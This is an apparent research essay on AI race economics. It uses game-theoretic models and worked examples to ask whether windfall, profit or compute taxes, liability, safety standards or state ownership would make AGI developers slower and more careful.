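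Armstrong and colleagues also fixed each team's capability in advance. Real developers can raise theirs by buying chips and hiring researchers, and other models let developers choose how much to invest. Leads can also change during a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose their speed throughout the race, and a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. When the companies are level, both pause if their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but they race if it is far more capable than that. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain them early on but not when the danger is greatest.

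In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race in which unsafe choices sped up a player's progress but added to that player's own risk. Players chose the unsafe option less often when they were ahead, and more often when they were behind or their opponent had just chosen it. This supports the idea that a secure lead lets developers be more cautious, but the pattern comes from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own pay-offs, not a disaster for everyone.

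Finally, the model assumes that the winner can divide the prize. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to include market share or economic power as well as profit, but a government can tax profit far more easily than power. Suppose that half of the 0.8 prize is money and half is power, and the government wastes whatever it collects. Even a 100% tax on the money would then raise the winner's safety only from 0.25 to 0.30. If the whole prize were money, the same tax would leave nothing to race for, and the winner could choose complete safety.

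### Evidence from races between scientists

Nobody has observed races to AGI with prizes of different sizes, so the nearest evidence comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), which studies scientists competing to be the first to publish a protein's three-dimensional structure. These scientists face a choice similar to that of AI developers, since spending more time on a structure makes it more accurate but gives rivals a chance to publish first.

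In Hill and Stein's model of this race, scientists rush more when the first team gets a much larger share of the credit than the second. A more important protein raises both teams' rewards in proportion, so importance by itself doesn't affect how long they take. But it also attracts more competitors, which makes everyone hurry. A smaller prize might therefore make an AI race safer by keeping some developers out, even if it left the relative gap between first and second unchanged.

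The data come from a public archive that scores every protein structure on objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's importance from what scientists knew before they started work on it, then compared proteins near the top of the range with those near the bottom. Scientists finished the structures of the more important proteins over two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference.

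Important proteins might simply be harder to work out. To check, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded scientists whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work should have dropped just as much for important proteins, but it dropped less. This is good evidence that competing to be first makes people careless. It is weaker evidence for prize-sharing, because nobody changed the gap between the first and second rewards. Mistakes are also much cheaper to fix in this field, where another team can redo a poor structure for about $120,000.

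Hill and Stein suggest making the rewards for first and second place more equal. Some journals have promised to treat a paper the same way even if a rival has just published the same result. But Hill and Stein don't recommend reducing competition in science overall, because competition may also make researchers work harder.

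## How high would the tax have to be, and what should it fall on?

In the example below, which uses Naudé and Dimitri's contest model, developers stop investing once the tax reaches 75%. But the model covers only how much developers spend, not how careful they are. It also leaves out deductions, which nearly every profit tax allows and which could make even a very high rate ineffective.

### A contest in which everyone pays

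Two teams compete to build the first AGI. Each decides how much to invest, x, and pays for it whether or not it wins. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. A team's chance of winning is

a·x / (b + x + rival's x).

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. If b were zero, a team without a rival could reach the maximum chance a with almost no investment. Each unit of investment costs a share c of the prize. Both teams may fail.

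Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the best possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. This fits a developer with a mission better than one who wants profit. Such a team keeps investing until its expected winnings only just cover its costs. Without a rival, that happens when it has invested

a/c − b,

which Naudé and Dimitri call its competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient invests this amount, and weaker teams stay out because they would lose money. Teams with equal coefficients can split the total between them in any way.

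Suppose the prize is $1 trillion and the leading team has a = 0.8, c = 0.2 and b = 1. Each unit of investment then costs $200 billion. The team's coefficient is 3, so it spends $600 billion for a 60% chance of winning and expects to break even.

If the government takes a share t of the prize, the coefficient becomes (1 − t)a/c − b. At a 50% tax the team invests only one unit, paying $200 billion for a 40% chance of keeping $500 billion. The team stops investing when t reaches 1 − bc/a, which is 75% in this example.

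That cut-off depends heavily on the size of the prize relative to the cost of research. If the prize were ten times as large and research cost the same, c would be 0.02 and the cut-off 97.5%. Developers who expect AGI to be worth many times what it costs would therefore keep investing unless the tax were extremely high.

The teams in this model make no choices about safety, so the model can show that a tax reduces investment but not that it makes anyone more careful. The 50% tax cuts the chance that the team builds AGI from 60% to 40%, which makes both safe and dangerous AGI less likely.

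Less investment could still help indirectly by leaving fewer teams in the race, which usually reduces the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the leader above wants profit instead of victory and so invests less, leaving room for a weaker team that has a = 0.6 and still wants to win. Without a tax, both compete. The weaker team drops out above a rate of about 56%, and the leader continues alone until the rate reaches 75%. Between those rates, the tax removes the rival that the leader might have cut corners to beat.

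Armstrong and colleagues' model has the opposite limitation, since its teams choose their safety but not their investment. In the race used earlier, complete safety required the winner to give up about 79% of the prize if the money went to causes that developers like, or about 94% if the government wasted it. Low tax rates increase safety much less than they reduce investment. A 25% tax would cut investment in the contest by a third, but would raise safety in the race only from 0.25 to 0.27 if the revenue were wasted.

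### A tax that rises with danger

Naudé and Dimitri recommend a tax rate that depends on how friendly the winning system is. The government would score the system's friendliness from 0 to 1, then charge a low rate on a friendly system and up to 100% on the least friendly. If the rate were one minus the score, a system that scored 0.9 would be taxed at 10% and one that scored 0.5 at 50%. In the worked example, a team that expected a score of 0.25 or less would not invest.

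Teams in the contest can't change their scores, so the tax there only discourages those that expect a bad one. Real developers can improve theirs, and a graded tax would reward them for it. In the race model, a graded tax raises safety more than a flat one at the same rate. Suppose the government set the rate equal to the winner's chance of causing a disaster and wasted the revenue. With the same lead and a prize of 0.8, the winner's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.42, and the rate would settle at 58%. A flat tax of 58% would raise safety only to 0.32.

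The tax depends on the score being right. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar modern idea, in which developers pay less tax if their systems do well on safety benchmarks. They warn that a developer may pass the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk, and they consider both the probability and the expected harm of a catastrophe inherently speculative. Anthropic already struggles to tell whether a model has crossed the company's own thresholds, and a score that decided a tax bill of hundreds of billions of dollars would also give developers a strong incentive to game it.

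The government would also have to judge whether a system is dangerous without waiting for the outcome. Harm would be the best evidence that a system is unfriendly, but a disaster that ruined the developer would leave no prize to tax. The 100% rate would then collect nothing, and it would add no deterrent, because the developer already stood to lose everything. To have any effect, the tax must fall on systems that were dangerous but happened to work.

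The government would also have to collect the tax from a winner that might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. It could instead take a deposit before training began and return some of it according to the system's safety score. That would solve the collection problem, but the government would still have to measure how dangerous the system was. If it could do that well, it might do better to forbid the release of a dangerous system than to charge for it. Faivre and Cen note that companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on, which is most worrying when the harm is irreversible.

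### Second prizes raise investment

Naudé and Dimitri also want governments to reward intermediate results, meaning advanced AI that falls short of the dominant system. In their model this second prize has the opposite effect to a tax, and they point out that their tax is mathematically the same as a negative second prize. A second prize worth α, which a team has at most a chance d of getting, raises a to a + αd. A team with a = 0.4, c = 0.1 and b = 1 invests 3 without a second prize, but 4 if it also has up to a 50% chance of a second prize worth a fifth of the first.

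They defend the combination by arguing that higher investment would make entry harder, keeping weaker teams out and improving quality. Elsewhere in the paper, they find that an intermediate prize attracts more competitors and makes the dominant AGI more likely, and public control therefore more urgent. These claims are hard to reconcile. The model better supports the second, because an extra reward can make competing worthwhile for a team that would otherwise have stayed out.

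A better argument for second prizes comes from the race model, where a prize for the runner-up makes losing less bad, so the leader can take more precautions. That argument requires a prize for coming second, but Naudé and Dimitri's prize goes to any team that reaches the intermediate result, including the eventual loser and possibly both teams. They propose that governments pay it by buying AI on conditions, such as limits on the system's autonomy, and those conditions would probably improve safety more than the money would.

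### Why an ordinary profit tax may change nothing

Naudé and Dimitri's tax takes a share of the prize and ignores what the winner spent to get it. An ordinary profit tax lets a company subtract its costs first. If developers can deduct all their research costs, and the government refunds the same share of any loss, a team's expected profit after tax is

(1 − t) × [a·x / (b + x + rival's x) − c·x].

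The expression in square brackets is the expected profit without a tax. Multiplying it by 1 − t makes it smaller but doesn't change the level of investment at which it reaches zero or is highest. Every team therefore invests the same amount as before, for any tax rate below 100%.

In the worked example, the team spends $600 billion for a 60% chance of $1 trillion. With a 50% tax, it keeps $200 billion of its $400 billion profit if it wins. If it loses, the government refunds $300 billion of the $600 billion the team spent. A 60% chance of gaining $200 billion balances a 40% chance of losing $300 billion, so the team still breaks even and invests three units, as it would without the tax. *Cash-Flow Tax*, an online reference entry, calls the government a "silent partner" under such a tax because it pays a share of every investment and takes the same share of every return. The entry traces the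 result to the economist E. Cary Brown in 1948.

Norway has something close to this for oil. Its combined tax rate on additional oil profit is 78%, according to Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. Most of that comes from a special tax. Companies deduct their investments immediately when calculating it, and the state reimburses the special tax's share of any loss the following year. This design is meant to ensure that any project worth doing before tax is still worth doing after it. Norway expected about 374 billion kroner from taxes on the industry in 2025.

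An earlier Norwegian reform let oil companies deduct their investments at once instead of waiting until a field was producing. According to Industriminne's *New tax regime*, a history of the Gullfaks oil field, this made the state more like a co-owner and stimulated activity. When oil demand collapsed in 2020, parliament temporarily let companies deduct 124% of their investments from the special tax. Norway designed these rules to keep companies investing, so copying them for AI would be a poor way to slow a race, however high the tax rate.

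American law already provides part of this. *Internal Revenue Code Section 174A* lets companies deduct domestic research spending in the year they incur it. From 2022 until Congress restored this treatment in 2025, companies had to spread the deduction over five years (Baker McKenzie, 2025). But a company without profits has to carry its losses forward, and can generally use them to offset only up to 80% of its taxable income in a later year (The Tax Adviser). A developer that loses the race and never makes a profit therefore gets no tax relief for its losses.

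The treatment of losers makes a large difference. For the leading team in the worked example, investment would be:

| Treatment of research costs | No tax | 50% tax | 75% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deducts them | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner deducts them, but a loser gets no refund | 3 | 1.67 | 0 |
| The winner deducts them and a loser gets a refund | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### When a profit tax does slow spending

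Full refunds may be politically impossible. The Centre for Independent Studies (2025), an Australian think tank that opposes a cash-flow tax, argues that no government can deliver them in practice and that governments are tempted to break their promises once companies have invested. This is a serious objection if the goal is to keep companies investing, but it is closer to an advantage for slowing a race, since developers who doubt that they will get a refund will invest less. The think tank may also overstate the difficulty, because Norway's *Petroleum Taxation Act* allows a company that stops its oil business to claim the tax value of its remaining losses from the state.

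A government can also avoid the deduction problem by taxing winnings at a higher rate than the one at which developers deduct their costs, for example with a windfall tax. Suppose developers deduct research at an ordinary rate of 20%, with refunds for losers, but the winner pays 50% on the prize. Investment in the worked example falls from 3 to 1.5. It would stay at 3 if developers could also deduct research at 50%.

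The result also assumes that developers can raise as much money as they want on fair terms. But a start-up has to find the whole $600 billion before it gets any refund, and investors may not lend against a promise of one. A tax on the profits from its current products also leaves it with less cash to invest. Refunds, however, would give state money to a developer that has run out of willing investors, which it could spend on racing.

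Power causes a different problem, because a government can refund costs but can't collect a share of power. If half the prize is money and half is power, a 50% profit tax with full refunds takes a quarter of the prize but pays half the costs. The tax would in effect subsidise a developer who races for power, and investment in the worked example would rise from 3 to 5.

Economists who design taxes usually want to avoid slowing investment. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the return on an investment into the normal return, which is the minimum needed to persuade someone to invest, and rent, which is anything above that. They reason that a government could tax rent at close to 100% without distorting investment, because investors would, by definition, have invested without it.

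In a race, a profit that looks like rent may be a reward for taking a risk. The winner in the worked example makes a profit of $400 billion, but only after accepting a 40% risk of losing $600 billion. Its expected profit before the contest was zero, so it earned no rent. Korinek and Lockwood warn against confusing rent with the reward for risk. A government that taxed the whole $400 billion as rent, and refunded nothing to losers, would discourage investment. That would be a mistake by their standards, but the tax considered here is meant to discourage investment.

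Even a fully refunded tax could affect how careful developers are. When a developer chooses between another month of testing and an early release, it has already spent most of its research money, and the deduction is worth the same whether the developer finishes first or second. The tax still takes a share of the winnings, so it can make developers more careful in the way the race model describes, unless they care only about profit.

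### What the tax should fall on

Faivre and Cen compare ways of taxing AI by the harm each would correct or the money it would raise, and Korinek and Lockwood compare them as sources of revenue. Neither paper asks which would slow a race. Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave out taxes meant to steer behaviour, including those aimed at existential risk. Applying the two models to the main candidates gives a different ranking from theirs:

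| Tax on | When the developer pays | Effect on the reward for coming first | Effect on the cost of going faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit | In profitable years | Shrinks it, along with every other profit | Lowers it, because the state bears part of the cost |
| Profit above a high threshold | Only after exceptional success | Shrinks mainly the winner's extra gain | Little, if developers deduct costs at a lower rate |
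| Shares | When the state takes them | Shrinks existing owners' part of it | Shared with the state |
| Computing power | During training and use | None | Raises it |
| Tokens sold | When customers use the model | Shrinks it slightly | None on training |

A windfall tax, which falls on profit above a high threshold, fits the race models best. It takes most from the winner and leaves the runner-up's ordinary business alone, which reduces the risk in Gan's model. Faivre and Cen object that windfall taxes don't distinguish good uses of AI from harmful ones, and so don't put a price on any particular harm. They are right, so a windfall tax can't replace a corrective tax. But it does narrow the gap in after-tax profit between first and second place without anyone having to measure the harm.

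A profit tax also avoids some arguments about what counts as AI, because it can apply to a company's total profit. A government that wanted to tax only AI profits would have to separate them from, say, Google's advertising income. Faivre and Cen mention that it could do this by making companies put their AI business into a separate subsidiary. But profits are easier to move to a tax haven than data centres are.

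Taking shares looks more drastic than a tax but may slow spending less. If the state takes half of a company, as Sanders's bill would do, the remaining owners get half of all later gains and bear half of all later losses, just as they would under a 50% profit tax with full refunds. Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings because the state can collect a share of AI's returns without discouraging investment. However, investors would invest less if they expected the state to take more shares later. Korinek and Lockwood disclose in their working paper that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

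A tax on computing power makes it more expensive to develop AI quickly. In the contest model, a tax that doubles the cost of investment reduces investment as much as taking half the prize would. In the worked example, either one cuts it from 3 to 1. Developers would pay the tax before anyone knew who had won, so the state would never have to collect from an overwhelmingly powerful company. But the tax leaves the prize as large as ever, so it doesn't reduce the temptation to skip precautions at the end of the contest, and some versions could backfire by making safety research more expensive too.

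Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes inefficient as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, and would exempt AI development from them. That makes sense for raising revenue, but a tax meant to slow the race would target AI development. Faivre and Cen's approach is better suited to a race, since they argue for taxing production directly if the harm arises there and is hard to reverse.

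Whether a computing tax reaches the leading developers depends on its design. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on renting data-centre time would miss companies that own their data centres, unless it also covered internal use. A tax on data-centre electricity would cover both training and everyday use, but AI would be hard to separate from everything else that runs there. A tax that applied only above a certain model size would tempt developers to keep their models just under the threshold.

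Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists token taxes among current proposals, alongside taxes on wealth, robots and AI chips. The proposals made in 2026 centre on a levy on AI use, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). Supporters of these proposals mostly have aims other than slowing a race. *Position* (2026), for example, argues for research on token taxes as a way to protect public revenue when AI replaces workers.

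A token tax is a weak way to slow the race. Faivre and Cen note that it doesn't cover the training of new models, and Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt business customers. Nor would it cover the AI that developers use for their own research, because they don't sell those tokens. Taxing only the tokens they sell would give developers slightly more reason to move chips from serving customers to building their next model.

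## Could taxing developers make the race more dangerous?

A tax could make the race more dangerous by leaving developers less money for safety work. It could also lead them to rush to finish before it takes effect, or leave them with less to lose from a disaster. The effect depends largely on what is taxed and how many developers are racing.

### Taking money away from safety

Developers choose their precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and how much to invest in Naudé and Dimitri's. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

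They find that spreading the same resources over more firms makes a disaster more likely, because the firms put more of those resources into speed. A simpler model shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AI works is proportional to its spending on safety. In a race between two equal firms, spending 1% more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5%. In a race between five, it raises the chance by about 0.8%, because each firm accounts for less of the total. Each firm would therefore put a third of its resources into speed in the two-firm race and four-ninths in the five-firm race. If the industry has $90 billion altogether, the winner spends $30 billion on safety when there are two firms and $10 billion when there are five.

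If a tax took half of each firm's money, each would divide the rest in the same proportions and spend $15 billion on safety instead of $30 billion. AGI would arrive later but would be more likely to cause a disaster.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, whether taxing away developers' resources makes the race more dangerous depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources reduce the risk that it ends in disaster. Above that number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, because a rival's disaster would hurt them even if they had dropped out. Extra resources then increase the risk. In both cases, more resources bring AGI sooner.

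Taxing a crowded field of developers could delay AGI and make it safer, but taxing a few large firms could delay it and make it more dangerous. It isn't clear which describes the present industry. The delay itself might be useful if outside researchers used the time to improve safety methods, a possibility the model leaves out.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. The model also gives some support to the case for a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to slow down. A private firm that could credibly commit to going slowly would have a similar effect on its rivals.

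A tax might itself reduce the number of competitors, but the effect on safety depends heavily on what happens to the money of those that leave. Suppose a 50% tax drives three of the five firms out of the $90 billion race. If their resources move to the two remaining firms, the winner spends $15 billion on safety after tax, compared with $10 billion before. If the resources leave the industry, the winner spends only $6 billion.

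The danger comes mainly from taxes that developers pay while still racing, such as a tax on computing power or current profits. A windfall tax due after somebody has won takes nothing directly from a safety budget, although investors who expect it may provide less money.

### More expensive computing power

Developers use computing power for safety research as well as for making models more capable, so a tax on it raises the cost of both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when a higher price makes AI safer. Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them to win, and safety. Three numbers determine the result:

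- β is the percentage by which performance improves when a developer uses 1% more computing power on it.
- α is the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster improve when a developer uses 1% more computing power on safety.
- θ is the percentage by which those odds worsen when performance improves by 1%.

If the developers are identical, a higher price makes AI safer only when θ is greater than α/β, which means that extra performance reduces safety by more than a matching increase in safety research raises it.

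Take a developer with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, which is an 80% chance, and let α and β both be 0.5. If a tax leads it to halve its computing power for both purposes, the odds change by a factor of 0.5 raised to the power α − θβ:

| Damage that performance does to safety (θ) | Odds after the tax | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
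| 1.5 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |

Halving all computing power raises or lowers the risk by only about three percentage points. A real developer might also change how it divides the computing power, so these figures roughly indicate the size of the effect.

There was little evidence about the value of θ when Jensen and colleagues wrote. They mentioned one study in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, and took it as a sign that cheaper computing power might sometimes help safety. They tested their claims by solving their mathematical model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general. They also kept the number of developers fixed, so their result leaves out any benefit from a tax that drives some developers away.

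They found that a government could make a disaster as unlikely as it wished by subsidising a single developer heavily enough. Its rivals could not keep up, so the favoured developer could focus on safety. But a modest subsidy can increase the risk, because the developer may spend it on performance while its rivals are still close enough to compete. Even subsidising a developer that is somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous. A tax exemption for careful developers could fail in the same way, since it would also make their computing power cheaper than their rivals'. The result for a very large subsidy assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake would keep improving performance after its rivals had given up.

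### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a terrible disaster is not enough to restrain developers without a tax. Two rivals in Tan's model decide whether to release an AGI or let the other go first. A rival that holds back loses the prize and still suffers if the other's AGI causes a disaster. The expected harm from a disaster is the same whichever rival goes first, so it does not affect the decision.

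Suppose releasing an AGI costs $10 billion and the winner takes everything. The AGI has a 50% chance of working, and if it fails, it causes a disaster that costs each rival $100 billion, whoever released it. Going first is better than following once a working AGI is worth more than $20 billion, because a 50% chance of winning that much covers the release cost. But after counting its own disaster losses, the developer expects a profit only if the AGI is worth more than $120 billion. Between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both rivals want to go first even though they expect to lose money. If a disaster cost each of them $1 trillion, the region would stretch from $20 billion to $1.02 trillion.

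Once both rivals' losses count, release is worthwhile only if the AGI is worth at least $220 billion. Tan shows that a developer would wait until the AGI reached that value if it faced a private liability of twice what a disaster would cost one rival, or $200 billion here. Because there might be nobody left to collect the money after a disaster, the developer would deposit it in advance and lose it for releasing the AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no developer could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the scheme most useful for disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still delay release somewhat.

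Giving the loser about 45% of the prize would also raise the threshold from $20 billion to $220 billion. If we extend the model to taxes, a government that wasted the revenue would have to take about 91% of the prize to raise the threshold as much, because the loser would gain nothing. A profit tax with full deductions and refunds would leave the threshold at $20 billion, because it would reduce the cost of release in the same proportion as the prize.

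The cancelling depends on the strong assumption that the rival is about to release something equally dangerous. If the rival would also wait, holding back avoids the disaster for a time, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that rivals can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of coming first. Tan replies that their model covers the period before a race starts, and that this race has already started. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 fit poorly with that prediction, although neither ended the race.

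Developers that trust themselves more than their rivals are especially hard to restrain. In the same example, suppose a developer believes that its own AGI has a 60% chance of working and its rival's has a 50% chance. It expects going first to avoid $10 billion of disaster costs, which equals the cost of releasing the AGI. It would release the AGI even if the prize were worth nothing, so no tax on the prize could stop it. A worse possible disaster would make it more eager to go first.

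### Racing to beat the start date

A tax announced in advance gives developers a reason to release their AI before the tax begins. Suppose that in December a developer has an AGI worth $1 trillion if it works. Another month of testing would reduce the risk of a disaster from 10% to 5%, raising the AGI's expected value from $900 billion to $950 billion. But if every AGI released from January onwards faces a one-off tax of half its value, the developer can expect only $475 billion after another month of testing, compared with $900 billion from releasing in December.

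An annual profit tax gives developers much less reason to rush than a charge on release does, because most of the profit from an AGI would come after the tax had begun, whenever they released it. A tax on computing power also encourages rushing if developers can avoid it by training their models early. Almost any tax would have this effect if it exempted existing systems. A government could avoid most of the problem by taxing all systems, whatever their release date, from the day it announced the tax, although developers would still have some warning while legislators debated it.

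*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), which is marked as preliminary and incomplete, models a similar situation. Two developers choose when to release an AI that becomes better and safer the longer they work on it, and the first to release gets 70% of the market. In the main example, they release after 0.38 units of time, but releasing after 2.64 units would be best for society.

A regulator then makes developers submit a finished model and wait for approval. If the wait is 0.19 units, they submit at 0.19 and still release at 0.38. By Qi's formula, the model reaches only 17% of its potential quality instead of 32%, so the waiting period makes it more dangerous. This happens because developers can't improve a model during review. If they could, the wait would make the released model better. A tax's start date would similarly tempt developers to call a system finished before it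 was ready, even though it isn't a waiting period.

### Less to gain and less to lose

A large prize also gives a developer a reason to be careful, because a disaster that ruined the developer would destroy the prize as well. A developer with a secure lead has no need to hurry, so a tax may do nothing except weaken that reason.

Suppose the leading developer expects a prize of $400 billion and is considering a $10 billion safety project that would reduce the risk of a disaster by five percentage points. The project protects an expected $20 billion, so it is worth doing. After a 60% tax, the prize is $160 billion and the project protects only $8 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer drops it.

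Tax deductions can prevent this. If the developer can deduct the project's cost at the same 60% rate, it pays only $4 billion and goes ahead. The deductions that stop a profit tax from slowing investment also stop it from discouraging spending on safety. A windfall tax discourages safety less than a tax on everything, because it leaves the developer with an ordinary business to lose in a disaster.

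When rivals are close, the main drawback of a precaution is often the delay rather than the expense. A tax on the prize means a developer loses less by falling behind. It also gives the developer less reason to protect the prize, but the first effect can be larger. Taxing the prize is therefore most likely to help in a close race, and most likely to backfire when one developer is far ahead and can't deduct its safety spending.

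### Paying developers to be careful

Instead of relying on deductions, a government could pay for part of the safety work. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, argues that for every dollar AI labs spend on safety, they spend tens or even hundreds making their systems more capable. It proposes a tax credit for safety research and incentives for consumers to choose secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want to make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, partly because American politicians fear that regulation would let China get ahead.

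A 25% credit would cut the cost of the $10 billion project to $7.5 billion, so the developer would go ahead because the project would still be worth $8 billion after the tax. In the simple race between two firms, the same credit would increase safety work by a third and leave spending on speed unchanged.

A tax credit for safety spending works only if the tax authority can tell what counts as safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that safety spending is hard to separate from product improvements. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The paper argues that competition already gives companies good reason to prevent many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on unlikely catastrophes. A broad credit would therefore pay for a lot of work that developers would have done anyway, and they could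 spend the savings on developing AI faster. A credit limited to research on catastrophic risks would probably achieve more for the same money, though officials would have to defend a narrower definition.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewarding careful developers with punishing careless ones. In its model, teams either take precautions, which cost money and slow them down, or ignore them and risk losing everything they have gained. If ignoring precautions makes a team 50% faster, then when the risk of a disaster is between about 33% and 78%, teams ignore them even though society would be better off if they didn't. Above that range teams choose to be careful anyway, and below it the extra speed is worth the risk for everyone.

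Punishment can slow careless teams when the risk is moderate, but it holds back useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards avoid this problem because they make careful teams faster. Han and colleagues found that rewards led to safe, quick development in several scenarios.

This supports government subsidies less than it may seem to. In the model, the teams themselves reward and punish one another, for instance by sharing staff or reporting misconduct, and doing so slows down the team that does it. A disaster in the model also harms only the careless team. If it harmed the public as well, society would accept less risk for the sake of speed, which weakens the objection to punishment. And rewards that speed up careful developers are of limited use if even those developers don't yet know how to make AGI safe.

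### Joining a tax to standards and liability

In Qi's main example, a corrective tax on each release delays the release date from 0.38 to 0.78. This is less than a fifth of the way to the best date, but it recovers 54% of the lost welfare because the earliest improvements in safety matter most. The tax makes developers take account of the harm but doesn't remove the advantage of releasing first. A minimum quality standard removes that advantage, since nobody may release a model until it meets the standard.

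Qi concludes that the tax and the standard together would produce the best result, but in the model, a correctly set standard produces the same result without any tax. The tax would be useful mainly if the regulator set the standard too low or enforced it badly, both of which are easy to imagine.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) reach a similar view in *AI Safety and Competition*, using a more fully developed model. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI at once or test it first, and both AIs may share the same flaw. A first-mover advantage can push both firms to release too early. They can also release too late, because each waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe.

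The proposed remedy starts by making a firm liable for the same share of the harm from its AI as it receives of the benefit, so that it weighs the two as society would. A firm that receives a fifth of the benefit, for instance, would pay for a fifth of the harm. Adding a 50% profit tax would cut its share of the benefit to a tenth but leave its share of the harm at a fifth, making it more cautious than society wants. If the firm could deduct the damages from its taxable profit, its share of the harm would also fall to a tenth, and the two shares would match again.

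But liability doesn't remove the advantage of going first. Choi and colleagues favour reducing that advantage where possible, but they doubt that governments have good tools for doing so and consider direct regulation of risky releases a reasonable alternative. They also describe a study by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), who found that an ordinary corrective tax falls short because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks, and who proposed separate rules for experiments and for public release.

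*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals in Congress, as of early December 2026, for regulating the most advanced AI. None of them is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Because they rely on rules and penalties, they would complement a tax on the prize rather than replace it.

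Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the minimum standard in Qi's model, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. She had co-sponsored the original version, which called for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

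The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest towards combining standards with liability. It would require developers to have safety frameworks, fine them for violations and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Liability would come too late for the worst disasters, as Tan warns, but the government could fine developers before anyone was hurt.

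Rules can create deadlines, as taxes can. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which would give developers time, and an incentive, to release models before the rules applied. Congress could weaken that incentive by making the rules cover models already in use. If it chose the MONITOR Act's approval system, it could also let developers keep improving a model during the review, so they would gain less by submitting it too early.

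## What would state ownership add, and would current US plans do it?

Taxes, liability and standards all leave a company to decide how fast it works. A state that owned the company could make that decision itself. If it owned several developers, it would have little reason to let them race, because it would profit whichever came first. Senator Sanders's bill would give the American government half of every large AI company but forbid it to use its stake in this way. The smaller stakes that President Trump and OpenAI have discussed would barely change developers' incentives.

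### One owner for all the competitors

In the race used earlier, the leader is 0.2 ahead. A safe AI is worth 0.2 to everyone, and the winner also gets a prize of 0.8. With separate owners, the team behind would gain so much by overtaking that the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25 to stay ahead. If the state owned both teams, it would get the whole prize whichever won, so it would have no reason to let the team behind skip precautions to overtake. The leader could then choose complete safety.

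State ownership of half of each team has part of this effect. Suppose each team's other half has different private owners, and its board gives them and the state equal weight. The state gets half the prize, or 0.4, whichever team wins, but private owners get their 0.4 only if their own team wins. Averaging the two, a board values winning at 0.6 and losing at 0.4, and the leader's safety rises to 0.6. A 50% tax would raise it only to 0.30 if the government wasted the revenue. These figures come from extending the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who did not consider ownership.

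In an ordinary market, this would be an objection to common ownership, because rivals with the same owner have less reason to undercut each other, so customers pay more. Customers of AI companies might pay more too, but a government would want weaker competition if the competition endangered everyone else.

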